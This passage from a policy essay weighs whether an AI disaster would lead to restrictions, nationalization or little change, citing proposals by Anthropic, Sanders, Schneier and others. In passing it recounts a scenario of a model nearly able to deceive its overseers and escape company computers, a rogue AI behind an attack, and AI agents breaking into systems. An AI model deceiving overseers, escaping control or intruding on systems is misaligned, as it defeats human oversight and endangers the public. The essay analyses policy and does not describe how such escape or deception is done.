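The conditions aren't really independent, since an accident that hurts many people at once is also more likely to turn them against AI. Past accidents suggest some of the conditions aren't necessary. People who had just seen *The China Syndrome* can't have been completely surprised by Three Mile Island, yet the film may have strengthened their reaction. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests grew out of years of concern about fallout, not one sudden shock. The researchers also want limits strong enough to prevent superintelligence, while ordinary safety rules would need much less.

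The condition about having a policy ready is more persuasive. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the September 11 attacks, then used the attacks to justify doing so, even though Iraq was largely unrelated to them. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might similarly use a disaster caused by a much weaker AI to justify a ban.

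AI companies also have draft legislation ready. Anthropic has proposed a bill under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman describes this as permission to hurt up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make harm below it acceptable. But if Congress passed such a bill after an accident, the industry would have helped decide how strict the response was.

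Officials might also restrict AI broadly because they lack more precise tools. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. One was presumably Claude Fable 5. Officials who did this over a reported jailbreak might do more after a fatal accident, though the outage was short.

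### Too dangerous for private companies

The 2024 paper *AI Emergency Preparedness* gives the most detailed argument that an emergency would end in state control. In its scenario, a company's new model speeds up AI research about tenfold. Tests show that the model is nearly able to deceive the scientists who oversee it and may soon be able to escape the company's computers. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear that a less careful rival would build the same thing.

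The paper recommends a halt at this point, within 48 hours of the warning signs and before the model does any harm. Nationalization would follow because private companies could not protect the weights well enough or stop racing one another. The government would then seek an agreement with China. If that failed, it might continue in a national project while limiting China's access to computing power and research.

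The reasoning is plausible if officials believe the danger. It's less plausible that they would find out in time, since the scenario depends on evaluators, whistleblowers or the company raising the alarm. The government could also solve both problems without owning the companies, by requiring stronger security and imposing the same limits on all of them, as regulators did with nuclear plants. Nationalization would end the race between American companies, but the paper itself warns that a race with China could continue and leave scientists too little time to make the systems safe.

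Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, makes a more general version of the argument in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, written shortly after Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins. He asks why a technology that Anthropic's chief executive compares to weapons-grade nuclear material is still almost unregulated.

The nuclear comparison supports strict control better than it supports a government monopoly. A warhead has no commercial use, while a single AI model can write software, help a doctor and plan a cyberattack. Private companies run reactors under licence, and Daalder himself mentions the international rules for civilian nuclear technology. Similar licensing might suit an AI system that resembles a reactor more than a bomb.

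AI's military value is another reason to expect state control. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump signed a directive on June 5, 2026, to get the most advanced AI systems to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. If the military came to depend on a laboratory, officials would be reluctant to let an accident close it. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, predicted in March that Silicon Valley would bring about nationalization if it destroyed office jobs and refused to help the military. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had also wondered about nationalization and thought a government project might be a better way to build human-level AI, though he said he didn't know what would happen.

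Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that he hoped the government would neither nationalize AI companies nor take shares in them, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. "We don’t want government to get in the middle," he said. He spoke two months after the attack on Hugging Face, a visible but nearly harmless accident that had not persuaded him to support state ownership. His earlier dispute with Anthropic showed that an official can oppose ownership and still want a great deal of control over how the military uses a model.

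Most people who call for state ownership aren't responding to an accident. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would give the public half of the shares in the largest AI companies, because he believes everyone should benefit from the wealth those companies create. Trump was also interested in a public stake. By October, Sanders was calling for a pause in advanced AI development as well. The two policies are compatible, but a pause would reduce the value of a public fund that owned half the industry.

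In *Government AI is a terrible idea*, Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, makes this conflict part of his case against public stakes. He argues that political connections would replace competition, that regulators would favour the companies the state partly owned, and that taxpayers would have to rescue those companies if they failed. The European exercises support his point about regulators, since the officials there were reluctant to act against a company they had funded. His point about rescues is less convincing, because TEPCO and AIG were private when they failed and their governments rescued them anyway.

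Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders describe a more likely route to government ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They complain that both laboratories began with promises to protect humanity and now mainly protect their investors. A serious accident might lead the markets to reject a laboratory, making it cheap enough for the government to buy. But a bankrupt laboratory's staff and computers could also go to its rivals, so the government would need a reason to want them for itself.

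Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to a few rich men. He hopes the government will use the Defense Production Act to seize it without paying anything. The act no longer allows seizure, and the government would have to pay compensation in any case. His columns may still matter if they make nationalization a familiar idea that politicians can take up after a disaster.

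Adam Thierer rejects all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that every major technological revolution has led to calls for government control or ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. This is a good reason not to be impressed by the calls alone, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong or always fail. In 1946, for example, Congress gave the government a monopoly over nuclear technology.

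| Who | When | Position on state ownership | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Emergency Preparedness* | 2024 | Expects it in an emergency | Private companies could not manage the danger |
| Alex Karp | March 2026 | Predicts it under certain conditions | Lost jobs and refusal to help the military |
| Bernie Sanders | June 2026 | Wants half the shares of the largest companies | Sharing the wealth |
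| Adam Thierer | June 2026 | Opposes it | Every new technology attracts such demands |
| Schneier and Sanders | August 2026 | Want it if the markets reject the companies | The laboratories serve investors |
| Emil Michael | September 2026 | Opposes it | The government should not get in the middle |
| Spencer Ackerman | October–November 2026 | Wants it without payment | Private control of a dangerous weapon |

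Only one of the seven positions makes an AI emergency the trigger. If the government took shares in the laboratories after an accident, its main reasons might still be jobs, money or military needs. The positions also don't include probabilities, so it will be hard to tell afterwards whose judgement was good.

### Why little might change

An accident might also lead to neither restriction nor state control. The simplest reason is that people might blame something other than AI. In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, and caused shortages at petrol stations. Within three weeks, the government introduced compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipeline owners. An AI-driven attack on a water company might similarly lead to new rules for water companies. Michael, who already doubts that regulating AI would help, said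 he didn't know what kind of rule would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

Pipeline owners were a convenient target in 2021 because the criminals were abroad. An American laboratory whose own agents caused a disaster would be much easier to reach than those criminals, and its records could show what had happened if someone checked them. According to Daalder, Anthropic found its breaches only because it checked its logs after OpenAI's disclosure.

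Companies could also present better AI as the solution. In another version of the terrorist scenario from If Anyone Builds It, the attacker has to trick a model into helping, and the laboratories argue that a more intelligent model would have detected the trick. RAND's players found a similar argument persuasive even though no company made it. The best reply is that a government could give defenders access to existing models while delaying new ones. Officials would then have to decide who may use the best models, which is a step toward state control.

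The American economy's dependence on AI is another obstacle to a pause. Tom's Hardware reports that large technology companies have already spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure, and Axios's sources feared that slowing the work would hurt an already fragile economy. A halt to training new models would still leave existing ones running, just as Sweden kept its reactors running for years after promising to close them. The greater danger may be to investors, who have paid for data centres expecting much better models. Their losses could spread to banks and pension funds, and a government that feared a crash might end a pause early.

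Rivalry with China would make any lasting pause harder to defend. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, wants stronger regulation but thinks the race with China makes slowing down harder, according to GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026). Trump's advisers have used the rivalry to argue against rules. The rivalry could also favour state control, since a government that thinks it can't pause AI development may want to supervise it more closely.

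Rivals can limit a dangerous technology together when it threatens both of them, as Washington and Moscow did with the test ban. RAND's players wanted to work with China as soon as they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. But each government would first have to believe that the other had not caused the attack.

Open-weight models limit what even the two governments could achieve together. In the European exercises, once the competitor released its model, officials could no longer contain the threat by pressuring one company. A government can still slow the development of more powerful models, because few organizations have the money and computers to train them. But the models already in circulation would remain, so a law passed after an accident might do more to prevent new kinds of accidents than to prevent a repeat.
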